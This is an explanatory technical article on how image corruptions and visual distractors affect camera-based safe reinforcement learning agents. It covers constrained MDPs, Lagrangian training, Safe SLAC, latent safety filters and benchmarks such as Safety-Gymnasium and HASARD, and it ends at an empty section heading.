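# Image corruptions and visual distractors in vision-based safe reinforcement learning

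## Background: how a camera-based agent learns to respect a cost limit

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. At each time step the agent gets a description of its surroundings (the state), picks an action and receives a number, the reward. Its rule for picking actions is the policy, and training adjusts the policy to make the total reward over an episode, one run from start to finish, as high as possible on average. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which the agent incurs whenever it breaks a safety rule. The agent has to keep the total cost under a limit while pursuing reward. In vision-based safe reinforcement learning, the agent gets camera images in place of the state. How it handles the limit then depends on those images, which can change when a lens fogs up, a light fails or someone leaves an object in view.

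In a simple example, a small robot with one forward-facing camera drives across a flat floor towards a green goal. Blue patches mark hazard areas. The robot receives a reward when it reaches the goal, and a new goal then appears elsewhere. Every time step inside a blue patch adds one unit of cost. The scene is similar to the Goal task that Ji, Zhang and colleagues describe in *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a common set of simulated test environments.

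### Reward under a budget

The usual formal statement is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which the field takes from a 1999 book by Eitan Altman:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward, $c$ is the cost, and $d$ is the budget, the highest acceptable expected cost per episode. Many versions also discount later rewards and costs, so they count less than immediate ones. A common budget is 25. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) average a finished policy's cost over 128 test episodes and call the policy safe if the average is below 25. For the robot, that means spending fewer than 25 time steps per episode inside blue patches, on average.

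The limit applies to the average cost over episodes, so it does not cap the cost of any single episode. A robot that stays clear of every hazard in half its episodes and spends 48 steps inside hazards in each of the others has an average cost of 24, which is within the limit.

With a separate cost limit, the designer doesn't have to decide in advance how much reward to subtract for each step inside a hazard. A designer who instead trains an ordinary agent on reward minus cost has to choose that amount, and a poor guess gives either a robot that enters hazards too often or one that hardly moves.

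With a camera on the robot, the agent receives an observation $o_t$ instead of the state $s_t$. The observation reveals only part of the state, so the agent has to act on the history of observations and past actions, and the CMDP becomes a constrained partially observable Markov decision process. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) uses this formulation for a suite of first-person video-game tasks in which the camera covers 90 degrees, so most of the surroundings are out of view at any moment. Reward and cost still depend on the true state, so a robot standing in a blue patch incurs the cost even if the image shows clear floor.

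### The Lagrangian method

A widely used way to train an agent for a budget is to put a price on cost and let the price adjust itself. Write $J_R(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of a policy and $J_C(\pi)$ for its expected total cost. The Lagrangian method replaces the constrained problem with

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\,\max_\pi \; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

where the multiplier $\lambda$ is the price. Training alternates between two steps: improve the policy at the current price, then update the price by

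$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big)$$

with a small step size $\eta$. Suppose the budget is 25 and $\eta$ is 0.01. If the robot currently averages 40 steps in hazards per episode, $\lambda$ goes up by 0.15 and hazards become more expensive in the next round. If it averages 20, $\lambda$ goes down by 0.05 and the robot can afford to cut a few more corners.

How well this works depends heavily on the multiplier's value. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) compares agents trained with 25 fixed values of $\lambda$ against agents trained with automatic updates, on eight tasks. Values that were too low led to violations, and values that were too high led to timid agents with poor reward. The best value differed from task to task, and no update rule was best on every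 task. The plain update described above tended to leave agents close to the budget. On the four navigation tasks, average cost late in training was between 7.8 and 9.6 under a budget of 10, and between 19.9 and 26.7 under a budget of 25. This is expected, because the update lowers $\lambda$ whenever cost is below the budget. As a result, a trained agent may have little room for extra mistakes, whatever causes them.

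The multiplier $\lambda$ also lags behind the behaviour it is meant to correct. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that $\lambda$ adds up past violations, so cost can overshoot the limit and oscillate during training. They damp the oscillations by adding terms that respond to the current violation and its rate of change. Even then, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns, a Lagrangian method controls expected cost and should not be treated as a hard safety guarantee.

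After training, $\lambda$ normally stays fixed. It is a weight in the training objective, and the agent doesn't use it once training stops and the policy's parameters are frozen. If the robot starts driving through hazards in a new building, $\lambda$ does not increase in response.

There are exceptions. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, make the multiplier an input to the policy and keep updating it while the agent runs. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, start the multiplier at zero in each deployment and raise it after any episode that goes over budget. This lowered average cost in all five of their environments but also lowered final reward in four. Both designs need a report of the true cost during deployment, which a simulator provides but a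 real robot may not, and both react only after the agent has incurred the cost. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) needs no such report. Its agent adjusts each proposed action until a learned prediction of the action's cost falls within the limit, or until it runs out of attempts. But if that prediction is based on a misleading image, the adjustment will be too.

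### From pixels to action: Safe SLAC

Safe SLAC is a good agent to examine part by part because each part has a separate job. Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022) built it in *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* by adding cost to stochastic latent actor-critic (SLAC), an older method that used only reward.

The input is a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers. An encoder, a neural network that turns an image into a short vector, reduces this to a latent of 232 numbers. The rest of the agent receives only the latent. The network computes each latent from the new image, the previous latent and the last action, so information about a hazard that has just left the camera's view can persist in the latent for a while.

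A second component, the latent dynamics, predicts the next latent from the current latent and action, before the next image arrives. Other networks predict the image, the reward and the cost from the latents. Training fits all of these together by minimising

$$-\log p(o_{t+1}\mid z_{t+1}) - \log p(r_{t+1}\mid z_{t+1}) - \log p(c_{t+1}\mid z_{t+1}) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $z$ is the latent. The first three terms are small when the latent supports good predictions of the image, the reward and the cost. The last, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is small when the latent that the dynamics predicted agrees with the one that the network inferred after the image came in. Only the cost term asks specifically for hazard information. The image term favours storing anything visible, wallpaper included.

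Together these parts make up a world model, a network that predicts the next latent, and often reward and cost, from the current latent and action. Safe SLAC uses its world model mainly to obtain good latents, and trains the rest of the agent on recorded experience. Later designs rely more on the model. In *PIGDreamer* (2025), the policy learns entirely from 15-step sequences that the world model generates, and *SafeDreamer* (2023) combines the Lagrangian method with planning inside the model.

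The agent also has two critics, networks that predict more than one step ahead. Given a latent and an action, the reward critic $Q^r$ estimates the reward still to come, and the cost critic $Q^c$, which Hogewind and colleagues call a safety critic, estimates the cost still to come. Training moves each critic's prediction for the current step toward the reward or cost just received plus the critic's discounted prediction for the next step.

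The policy takes the latent and outputs an action. It trains to minimise

$$\alpha \log \pi(a\mid z) - Q^r(z,a) + \lambda\,Q^c(z,a)$$

The first term keeps the actions varied enough for exploration. The other two apply the same Lagrangian trade-off to a single decision. Suppose a blue patch lies between the robot and the goal. Driving through it has an estimated reward of 10 and an estimated cost of 4; going around has a reward of 8 and a cost of 0.5. Driving through scores higher at $\lambda = 0.1$ (9.6 against 7.95), but going around scores higher at $\lambda = 1$ (7.5 against 6).

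Hogewind and colleagues updated $\lambda$ from the actual cost of each training episode rather than from the cost critic's estimates. They found the estimates too biased for this purpose, and the agent failed to learn safe policies when $\lambda$ was updated from them. They excluded test episodes from the update.

After training, Safe SLAC chooses actions using only the mappings from image to latent and from latent to action. The cost predictor and cost critic shaped the policy, but neither checks its actions during deployment. If the latent omits a hazard, no other component can detect it.

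### What can change in the picture

It helps to write the image as

$$o = g(s, e)$$

where $s$ is the state that fixes reward and cost, $e$ is appearance, and $g$ stands for the camera or renderer. For the robot, $s$ holds the positions of the robot, the goal and the hazard areas. Appearance covers the lighting, the pattern of the floor, the posters on the wall and the condition of the lens. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, used an early form of this split. Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), in *KAGE-Bench*, built a platform game around it, in which the visual settings alter the image and leave movement and reward untouched. Neither work has a cost limit, but cost fits in the same way, as a function of $s$ and the action.

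The important question about any change in $e$ is whether $s$ can still be recovered from the image. *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (Efroni, Misra and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent walking past a pond. The ducks, ripples and sunlight fill the image with activity irrelevant to the task, yet the image still determines where the agent is. The paper's formal condition is that no two different underlying states can produce the same image, so some function maps each image back to its state.

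A visual distractor, visible content with no bearing on reward, cost or movement, leaves that function in existence. So does an ordinary change of appearance such as a new carpet. An image corruption degrades the picture of the scene, and it can destroy the function. If heavy blur produces the same grey smear whether or not a blue patch lies ahead, then no policy can respond correctly to both cases from that image, however well anyone trains it. Memory of earlier frames helps for a few steps at best. (A forward-facing camera never shows the full state even on a good day, so the fair comparison is with what the clean image would have revealed.)

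Even when an image contains the information an agent needs, the agent may not learn to use it. Song and colleagues found that agents playing the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog* relied on the on-screen timer and the clouds, which happen to change as the player advances. An agent that received only the scoreboard still reached the full training reward. When the researchers blacked out the scoreboard during training, average reward on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another.

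Five kinds of change cover most of the experiments in this field, and the robot can meet all of them.

Lighting changes are usually the mildest corruption. When someone dims the lamps, every pixel darkens, but the blue patches keep their edges. Low sun through a window, however, can wash out part of the floor completely, hiding whatever lies there from the camera. A shadow can also look like a blue patch, so the robot swerves to avoid a hazard that isn't there.

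A change of texture or colour might replace grey concrete with patterned carpet and leave the hazards visible. But the agent could no longer pick them out by colour if the new floor were the same blue as the hazard patches, or if the patches were the same green as the goal. Cost depends on where the patches are, not on their colour, so their colour belongs to $e$. Yet if colour is the only cue that separates hazard from goal, changing it removes part of $s$ from the image.

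Blur mixes neighbouring pixels. A distant hazard may cover only a few pixels in a 64-by-64 image, so it fades into the floor under much milder blur than a nearby one does. The robot may then miss the hazard and keep driving until it is close enough for the hazard to reappear in the image.

Occlusion hides part of the image, as when mud covers the lens or a box sits in front of it. It can also occur without tampering. In one of Hogewind and colleagues' tasks, the robot pushes a box to the goal, and the box blocks the camera's view of the surroundings as it moves. Safe SLAC stayed within the cost budget on this task, but its reward improved little, while agents that used other sensors instead of a camera earned far more. The researchers attribute Safe SLAC's low reward to the blocked view.

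The standard distractor is an irrelevant object, such as a ball rolling along the far wall or a chair outside the driving area, but usage varies. *VIGOR* (2026) counts background colour, camera position and background video as "distractions". Whether an object is irrelevant depends on the task, not on how the object looks. In driving, *DMC-VB* (2024) treats other vehicles and obstacles as part of the task state and only the scenery as background. *HASARD* has decoy items that earn no reward but add to the load the agent carries. Overloading incurs a cost in that task, so the decoys are part of $s$ despite their name. Similarly, the chair outside the robot's driving area is a distractor only while it stands clear of the blue patches. If it is pushed in front of one, it becomes an occlusion.

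## Theory: how a changed image becomes a constraint violation

Cost depends on the true state and the robot's action, so a foggy lens or a new carpet affects cost only if it changes what the robot does near a real hazard. The robot can miss a hazard, see one that isn't there, perceive one in the wrong place, or perceive one too late to stop. Avoiding a hazard that isn't there mostly lowers reward. The other three errors raise cost, often with little effect on reward.

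### Four perceptual errors

In the earlier example at $\lambda = 1$, the detour scored 7.5 and driving through the blue patch scored 6. If blur removes the patch from the latent, the estimated cost of driving straight falls to zero and its score rises to 10, so the robot drives through. Missing the hazard raises the robot's reward from 8 to 10 and its actual cost from 0.5 to 4.

Suppose instead that the floor is clear but a shadow looks like a patch, creating a phantom hazard. The agent again scores the two routes at 6 and 7.5, so it takes the detour and earns a reward of 8 instead of 10, with no safety cost. With enough phantom hazards, the robot may stop moving altogether, which ruins the reward but keeps the safety cost at zero.

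Engineers who work on automated driving use a similar split. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) links perception errors to collisions and separates errors that overestimate risk from errors that underestimate it. An overestimate can still do harm if the car reacts dangerously, for example by braking for a pedestrian who isn't there (*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, 2021). Oboril and colleagues left false alarms out of their estimate because they calculated that, on German motorways, a false alarm would have to cause more than a second of hard braking before it could lead to a severe rear-end collision.

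That may be too generous to phantoms in other settings. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a car that has to pick a gap in cross traffic, and fed its controller one kind of perceptual error at a time. Over 18,356 runs, hiding a vehicle multiplied the odds of a collision by 5.2, rotating the perceived positions by 2.5, adding a phantom vehicle by 2.2 and delaying the information by 1.8. A likely reason for the phantom's effect is that the controller reschedules its crossing around a car that isn't there and arrives in front of one that is. The floor robot could do something similar by swerving around a shadow into a real patch. So a phantom is cheap in cost only where there is free space to avoid it. (The controller followed fixed rules and the study used a single intersection, so the exact multipliers shouldn't be carried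 over to a learned policy.)

A robot that perceives a hazard in the wrong place avoids that place and ignores the hazard's actual location, so the error combines a phantom with a miss. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) notes that a large position error can count as both a false positive and a false negative. Whether the error incurs cost depends on its direction and on the robot's clearance. Suppose the robot normally passes 30 cm from a patch. If it perceives the patch 20 cm farther from its path than it is, it still clears the patch by 10 cm, but an error of 40 cm puts it 10 cm inside. An error in the opposite direction only makes the detour longer. At the simulated intersection, where traffic came from the left, rotating perceived positions 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by 7.2, while no rotation to the left had a significant effect.

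Whether the robot perceives a hazard too late depends on its speed. At speed $v$, with reaction time $\tau$ and braking deceleration $b$, it needs a distance of

$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

to stop. A robot moving at 1 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.2 s and a deceleration of 1 m/s², needs 0.7 m. If blur hides a patch until it is 0.5 m away, the robot stops 20 cm inside. At half the speed it needs about 0.23 m and stops in time, with the same blur and the same encoder. Nascimento and colleagues found a threshold of this sort: a delay of about 0.29 s had no significant effect on collision odds, and one of about 0.58 s tripled them.

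Even a clean image may not show that a violation is coming. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm pour from an opaque bottle that might or might not contain rice. The camera shows a spill once it happens, but not whether the bottle contains rice, which they call a prediction gap. With the camera alone, their world model put the chance of a spill below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that caused one. In an estimation gap, the image doesn't even show whether the robot is violating the constraint now, as when a robot has to judge the temperature of melting wax from a colour image.

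### From miss rate to episode cost

To get from single errors to a budget, suppose the robot comes close to $N$ hazards in an episode. For encounter $i$, let $M_i$ be 1 if the robot misses the hazard and 0 otherwise, and let $K_i$ be the cost that a miss then incurs. The total cost of misses is $\sum_i M_i K_i$. If each encounter has the same miss rate $m$, a miss costs $k$ on average, and misses don't change the number of encounters, the expected cost is

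$$\mathbb{E}[C_{\text{miss}}] \approx N \times m \times k$$

or exposure times miss rate times cost per miss. Oboril and colleagues use the same reasoning for collisions. They multiply the rate of perception errors by the probability that the car is in a situation where an error would cause a collision, and assume that the two are independent. In their motorway data, about 20% of severe misses would fall in such a situation. The cost version needs the extra factor $k$ because a CMDP adds up cost over time steps. Exposure counts only hazards that the robot comes close to, since, as *The missing link* (2021) points out, failing to detect a vehicle nearby may be hazardous while the same error far away may be harmless.

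In an example of the formula with invented numbers, the robot has 20 encounters per episode, each miss adds 20 units of cost (20 time steps inside a patch), and the budget is 25.

| Miss rate | Missed patches per episode | Expected cost | Within the budget of 25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 20 | Yes |
| 6.25% | 1.25 | 25 | Just |
| 10% | 2 | 40 | No |

Raising the miss rate from 5% to 10% doubles the cost and takes the robot well over budget. Its reward hardly changes, because it still handles 18 of the 20 encounters correctly instead of 19, and the extra miss results in a shortcut. Tracking only how often the robot reaches its goal would not reveal the problem.

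The table also leaves out every source of cost except misses. A Lagrangian agent incurs some cost on purpose to get more reward. If that uses 15 of the 25 units, only 10 remain for misses, and the highest acceptable miss rate falls from 6.25% to 2.5%. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under its assumptions, an optimal policy uses its whole budget whenever breaking the limit would get more reward, which leaves none for misses.

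The miss rate here is per encounter, and it can differ greatly from the error rate per image. Suppose the encoder drops a patch from 10% of images, independently each time, and the robot gets ten images as it approaches. The chance of dropping the patch from all ten is one in ten billion. But errors caused by a strange carpet or a smear on the lens aren't independent. If the encoder drops a patch from one image, it will probably drop it from the next, so the miss rate per encounter may be close to 10%. Oboril and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their model, which treats one miss lasting 500 frames and 100 misses lasting five frames each as equally bad. Nascimento and colleagues compared errors that lasted for a whole run with errors that came and went, using the same set of nominal probabilities. The lasting errors multiplied collision odds by 3.9 and the intermittent ones by 2.3.

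Exposure can also change. Suppose dimmer lights make the robot so hesitant that it comes close to only four patches per episode, but it misses a quarter of them. The expected cost is $4 \times 0.25 \times 20 = 20$, the same as with 20 encounters and a 5% miss rate. The cost is still within budget even though the robot misses hazards at five times the rate. The reward would probably collapse, but the cost alone would not reveal the problem.

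### Why the agent does not correct itself

Training enforced the budget on average over the training images. If $e$ is the appearance of the scene and $p_{\text{train}}$ is the mix of appearances in training, the constraint was

$$\mathbb{E}_{e \sim p_{\text{train}}}\big[J_C(\pi, e)\big] \le d$$

Such an average can hide a high cost in rare conditions. If 95% of training episodes have good lighting and a cost of 20, and the remaining 5% have dim lighting and a cost of 100, the average is 24 and the policy satisfies the constraint. In a building where the lighting is always dim, the same policy has a cost of 100. The constraint doesn't limit the cost at all for appearances that never came up in training.

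Once the policy is running, the fixed multiplier can't respond to extra violations, and a real robot usually has no cost signal that could be used to update the multiplier. The robot would need another sensor to count its steps inside a patch, because a camera that missed the patch may also fail to show that the robot is standing in it.

Reward is a poor substitute for cost when measuring how observation errors affect safety. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, some deliberately chosen errors raised both cost and reward, while others cut reward with little effect on cost.

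The same work does put a ceiling on the damage. Suppose that the policy's action probabilities change by at most $L$ per unit of change in the observation, and that the observation changes by at most $\varepsilon$. Then one altered observation in state $s$ raises the expected discounted cost by at most

$$2L\varepsilon\left(p_s C_m + \frac{\gamma C_m}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

where $C_m$ is the highest possible cost of a single step, $p_s$ is the highest probability of entering a hazard on the next step, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $C_m = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the second term in the bracket is 99 and the first is at most 1. Even for a very smooth policy with $L\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound allows about two units of extra cost from one bad observation. That is loose, since it covers the worst that could follow.

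A more fundamental problem is that $\varepsilon$ is hard to interpret for images. Liu and colleagues tested agents that receive state measurements, where a small numerical error corresponds to a small physical one, but this doesn't hold for pixels. A new carpet changes nearly every pixel on the floor and may hide nothing, while erasing a distant patch can hide a hazard completely by changing only a few pixels. It is more useful to ask which physical states produce the same latent.

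### Two states, one latent

A learned safety filter can protect an agent that can't correct itself by replacing actions it predicts will lead to failure. Many such filters work on the latent, and some come with a proof of safety. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) examines when a proof about the latent also holds for the physical system. It may not hold, because an encoder discards information and can map two different states to the same latent.

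Let $h(x)$ measure the true safety of state $x$, with $h(x) \ge 0$ meaning safe, and let $E(x)$ be the latent that the encoder produces for $x$. A certificate is a function $\phi$ of the latent that never overstates safety, so $\phi(E(x)) \le h(x)$ for every reachable state $x$. If such a $\phi$ exists, keeping $\phi(E(x))$ at or above zero keeps the physical system safe.

The paper's counterexample has a state of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and an encoder that keeps only the first:

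$$z = x_1, \qquad \dot{x}_1 = u, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = b x_1 - a x_2, \qquad h = 1 - x_1 - \ell x_2$$

Here $u$ is the action, a dot marks a rate of change, and $a$ is negative, so $x_2$ grows by itself. In both of the following runs, $x_1$ starts at 0, no action is taken, and the latent stays at 0. If $x_2$ starts at 0, it stays there and $h$ stays at 1. If $x_2$ starts at 0.1, with $a = -1$ and $\ell = 0.5$, then $x_2 = 0.1e^{t}$ and $h = 1 - 0.05e^{t}$, which drops below zero at about $t = 3$ and keeps falling.

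No certificate can exist for this system, because $\phi$ has a single value at $z = 0$, and that value would have to lie below an $h$ that falls without limit. Checking the world model doesn't help, because it predicts the next latent exactly in both runs. No monitor that works from the history of latents and actions can distinguish the safe run from the unsafe one, because that history is the same in both.

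Mootz and colleagues reproduce the failure in a simulation of a pole balanced on a cart, using an encoder that keeps the pole's motion but drops the cart's position. Two runs had identical latent histories, but the cart left one end of its track after 1.8 seconds in one run and the opposite end after 9.0 seconds in the other.

This impossibility requires that the discarded quantity never influences the latent, that it grows by itself, and that true safety falls without limit as it grows. Without the third condition, a certificate is possible. For instance, if the harm from $x_2$ levels off at $\ell$, then $\phi(z) = 1 - z - \ell$ works because it always subtracts the maximum harm from $x_2$.

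For systems where a proof does carry over, the paper defines the fiber defect. A fiber is the set of reachable states that share a latent. Pick one reference state $x_z$ on each fiber; the defect $D(z)$ is the largest amount by which true safety elsewhere on the fiber falls below its value at $x_z$. The theorem then has three conditions:

1. Under the learned latent dynamics, $\phi$ satisfies the usual barrier inequality, $\dot{\phi} \ge -\alpha\phi$ for a constant $\alpha > 0$. The slope of $\phi$ is at most $L_\phi$, and the latent dynamics are wrong by at most $\gamma_z$.
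2. The defect has a finite upper limit $\bar{D}$ over all fibers.
3. At each reference state, $\phi$ doesn't overstate safety: $\phi(z) \le h(x_z)$.

If they hold, any run that starts with $\phi \ge -L_\phi\gamma_z/\alpha$ satisfies

$$h(x(t)) \ge -\left(\frac{L_\phi\gamma_z}{\alpha} + \bar{D}\right)$$

at all times. The right-hand side is zero or negative, so this only limits how unsafe the system can get. To guarantee $h \ge 0$, the designer has to build both margins into the barrier and check the inequality again. The defect stays finite if, for example, the discarded quantities settle down by themselves and safety changes at a limited rate along each fiber.

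### A hazard behind glare

Now let low sun wash out part of the floor in front of the robot, and let $h$ be the distance in metres to the edge of the nearest patch, negative inside it. In one state the washed-out floor is clear and the nearest patch is 2 m away. In another, the glare hides a patch whose edge is 0.3 m away. The image is the same, so the latent is too. (The theorem treats the latent as a function of the state, so the glare has to be part of the state here.)

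The first condition can hold because the world model predicts a washed-out floor and the camera delivers one, so the prediction error stays small. The second holds because a patch has a limited size, so $h$ can't fall forever. With the clear floor as the reference state, a barrier value of 2 meets the third. The hidden patch therefore doesn't rule out a certificate, but it makes the fiber defect at least 1.7 m. A designer who estimated the defect from clean images, with every patch visible, could have found a value near zero. The old certificate would then overstate the robot's clearance by 1.7 m, and nothing computed from the latent would reveal the error.

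With the correct margin, the robot has to treat the washed-out floor as if a patch were there. This is safe but can be very restrictive. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, considered the equivalent rule for traffic, assuming that every hidden position holds a vehicle moving at the worst possible speed, and concluded that it makes driving far too defensive. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure the trade-off by counting actions. They group similar latents and actions into cells and consider a filter that makes one decision per cell. To accept no unsafe action in the data, the filter must refuse every safe action that shares a cell with an unsafe one. If 100 logged actions fall in the glare cell and 10 of them lead into a hidden patch, the filter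 must refuse all 100, including the 90 safe ones.

Memory can reduce this problem. If the robot saw the patch just before sunlight hit the floor, an agent like Safe SLAC may still represent the patch in its latent state, so the two states no longer look alike. How much memory would help is unknown, because the theorem covers only encoders without memory and the paper's experiments used state measurements instead of images. The robot can also lose the certificate without exceeding its budget. The certificate guarantees that the robot never enters a patch, whereas a CMDP allows some entries, and one miss at 20 units would still fit within the budget of 25.

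Unlike full glare, a new carpet leaves the patch in the image, so if the latent omits the patch, the encoder dropped it. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian prove that a second encoder can recover at most what the first one dropped from the image. Retraining could therefore help with the carpet, as it could with the visible obstacle that their world model left out of its latent. Under full glare, the robot needs another viewpoint, another sensor or a slower speed.

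### What has to be measured

A simulator can fairly easily supply two of the three factors in the cost formula: the number of encounters with hazards and the cost of each miss. The miss rate is harder to get because it depends on what a particular encoder learned to rely on. When the image has lost the hazard, theory at least shows that the agent must choose between misses and phantoms. When the image still contains the hazard, as with a new carpet, mild blur or a ball rolling past, the miss rate could be anything from zero to 100%. Theory also doesn't settle whether the latent loses information about hazards before it loses information about goals.

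Testing how a changed image leads to constraint violations requires changing one visual factor at a time on a trained agent and recording encounters and misses along with total reward and cost. In the invented example, the test would show whether a given level of blur raises the miss rate above 6.25%.

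## Safety benchmarks that use images, and how agents do on clean images

Most published scores for camera-based safe agents come from clean images. Researchers train an agent in a simulator and test it on new episodes with the same colours, lighting and camera. Any experiment that blurs or recolours the image uses such a score as its baseline. But the score also depends on factors other than vision, including the number of hazards, the budget, the field of view and the training algorithm's settings.

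### Building, Race and FormulaOne

The floor robot's world of flat coloured patches resembles the navigation tasks in Safety-Gymnasium. The library's second suite, *Safe Vision*, has richer images and includes the Building, Race and FormulaOne tasks. Ji and colleagues render the scenes in colour, with an optional depth channel. In the first level of FormulaOne, the robot starts at one of seven checkpoints on a racetrack and has to reach a goal without hitting barriers or the fences along the track.

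The suite is harder physically as well as visually, because its objects have more complicated collision shapes. An agent that does worse in Building than on the flat floor may therefore have trouble with the images, the obstacles or both. In *HASARD*, Tomilin and colleagues criticise the suite because all three tasks are still navigation, the higher levels just add obstacles, and almost nothing moves except a few entities in Building that follow fixed paths. For a study of image changes, though, a nearly static scene is an advantage, because fewer other things could explain a rise in cost.

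Every Safe Vision task and every navigation task also has a version that gives the agent a vector of measurements instead of an image. Training one agent on each version shows how much worse an agent does with images. The vector version is the default, and users get images only by adding "Vision" to the task's name, so a published score for a Building task may come from an agent that used no images. Ji and colleagues' comparison of algorithms covers navigation and velocity tasks, but not Building, Race, FormulaOne or the Fading tasks.

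### Hazards that fade from view

Safety-Gymnasium's Fading tasks come close to having an image corruption built in. In *FadingEasy*, certain objects fade linearly until they are invisible, over 150 steps of a 1,000-step episode. The objects remain in place, so an invisible hazard still incurs cost and an invisible goal still gives reward. The idea comes from delayed matching-to-sample, a memory test in which the subject sees a pattern and has to recognise it after a delay.

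| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects that fade | Goal | Goal | Goal and hazards |
| Hazards | None | 8 | 10 |
| Vases | None | 1, without cost | 10, with cost |
| Side of the square where objects appear | 2 | 3 | 4 |

A faded goal reappears when the robot reaches it and the next goal begins, and faded hazards reappear when the robot incurs a cost. At level 2, a robot that never incurs a cost therefore spends the last 850 steps among invisible hazards, while one that regularly touches hazards keeps seeing where they are. If a brief touch costs one unit, six touches spaced 150 steps apart would keep the hazards at least faintly visible for the whole episode. The total cost of 6 is well within a budget of 25, so an agent could learn to enter a hazard on purpose to see the others. A fogged lens would not create this incentive, because touching a hazard would not clear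 the fog.

The step from level 1 to level 2 changes too much at once, although Safety-Gymnasium presents the levels as comparable. Level 2 hides the hazards, adds two more, and adds nine vases and a cost for colliding with them. The area also grows from 9 to 16 square units, so hazard density falls from 0.89 to 0.63 per square unit. Because vases don't fade, total cost at level 2 mixes collisions with visible objects and entries into invisible hazards. To isolate the effect of hiding hazards, a researcher would have to keep the level 2 layout and turn off only the hazards' fading. They would also have to check object counts and costs in FadingHard, the library's harder series, before attributing a difference between the two series to fading.

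Fading also happens during training, so an agent with memory can learn to note where the hazards are while it can still see them. FadingEasy therefore tests memory under a kind of image loss the agent has trained on, rather than how the agent copes with an unfamiliar kind.

### HASARD: six tasks in Doom

HASARD replaces the floor robot with a character in the video game *Doom*. Its main practical advantage is speed. On the same hardware, Tomilin and colleagues measured about 54,000 frames per second for HASARD and 180 for a Safety-Gymnasium task. At those rates, 500 million training steps take under three hours in HASARD and about a month in the Safety-Gymnasium task.

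Six algorithms were trained for 500 million steps on each of six tasks at three difficulty levels, with five random seeds (independent training runs). The game produces frames of 160 by 120 pixels, which the software shrinks to 128 by 72 before they reach the network. The network has a memory, so it can use earlier frames.

All six algorithms build on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. Plain PPO ignores cost. PPOCost subtracts cost from reward, PPOLag uses the ordinary Lagrangian method, and PPOPID uses the damped version from Stooke and colleagues. PPOSauté adds the remaining budget to the agent's input, and P3O raises a penalty when the agent breaks the limit.

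The constrained agents mostly settle near a cost of 50 on three tasks and near 5 on the other three, which suggests that their cost budgets were about 50 and 5. The table lists reward, then cost, for five of the tasks at Level 1, and includes a human player's scores over ten episodes.

| Task | What incurs cost | Approximate budget | PPO | PPOPID | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | Carrying too much weight | 50 | 9.7 / 109.3 | 9.0 / 49.8 | 18.6 / 42.8 |
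| Volcanic Venture | Standing on lava | 50 | 51.6 / 172.9 | 45.2 / 50.5 | 57.1 / 46.0 |
| Remedy Rush | Picking up harmful items | 5 | 50.8 / 52.4 | 38.2 / 4.9 | 51.0 / 5.7 |
| Collateral Damage | Killing neutral characters | 5 | 78.6 / 41.1 | 43.3 / 5.0 | 42.3 / 4.1 |
| Detonator's Dilemma | Hurting neutral characters or oneself | 5 | 29.7 / 14.3 | 26.5 / 5.3 | 31.5 / 4.5 |

In the sixth task, Precipice Plunge, the agent climbs down a cave and incurs cost when it falls. PPO jumps down, earning a reward of 243 with a cost of 476. PPOPID takes the winding path down, earning only 5% less reward than PPO with a cost of 44. In Collateral Damage, by contrast, staying within the cost budget reduces the reward by almost half.

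At the harder levels, PPOPID's cost stays near or below the apparent budget, but its reward drops. In Remedy Rush, reward falls from 38.2 at Level 1 to 32.9 and then 13.5 at the harder levels, while cost stays between 4.9 and 5.2. The Lagrangian method would produce this pattern. If harder images cause more mistakes during training, $\lambda$ rises and the agent becomes more cautious until its cost is back near the budget. Poor perception can therefore lower reward on clean images, even though it first raises cost. $\lambda$ stops adjusting when training ends.

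### Textures, decoys and darkness

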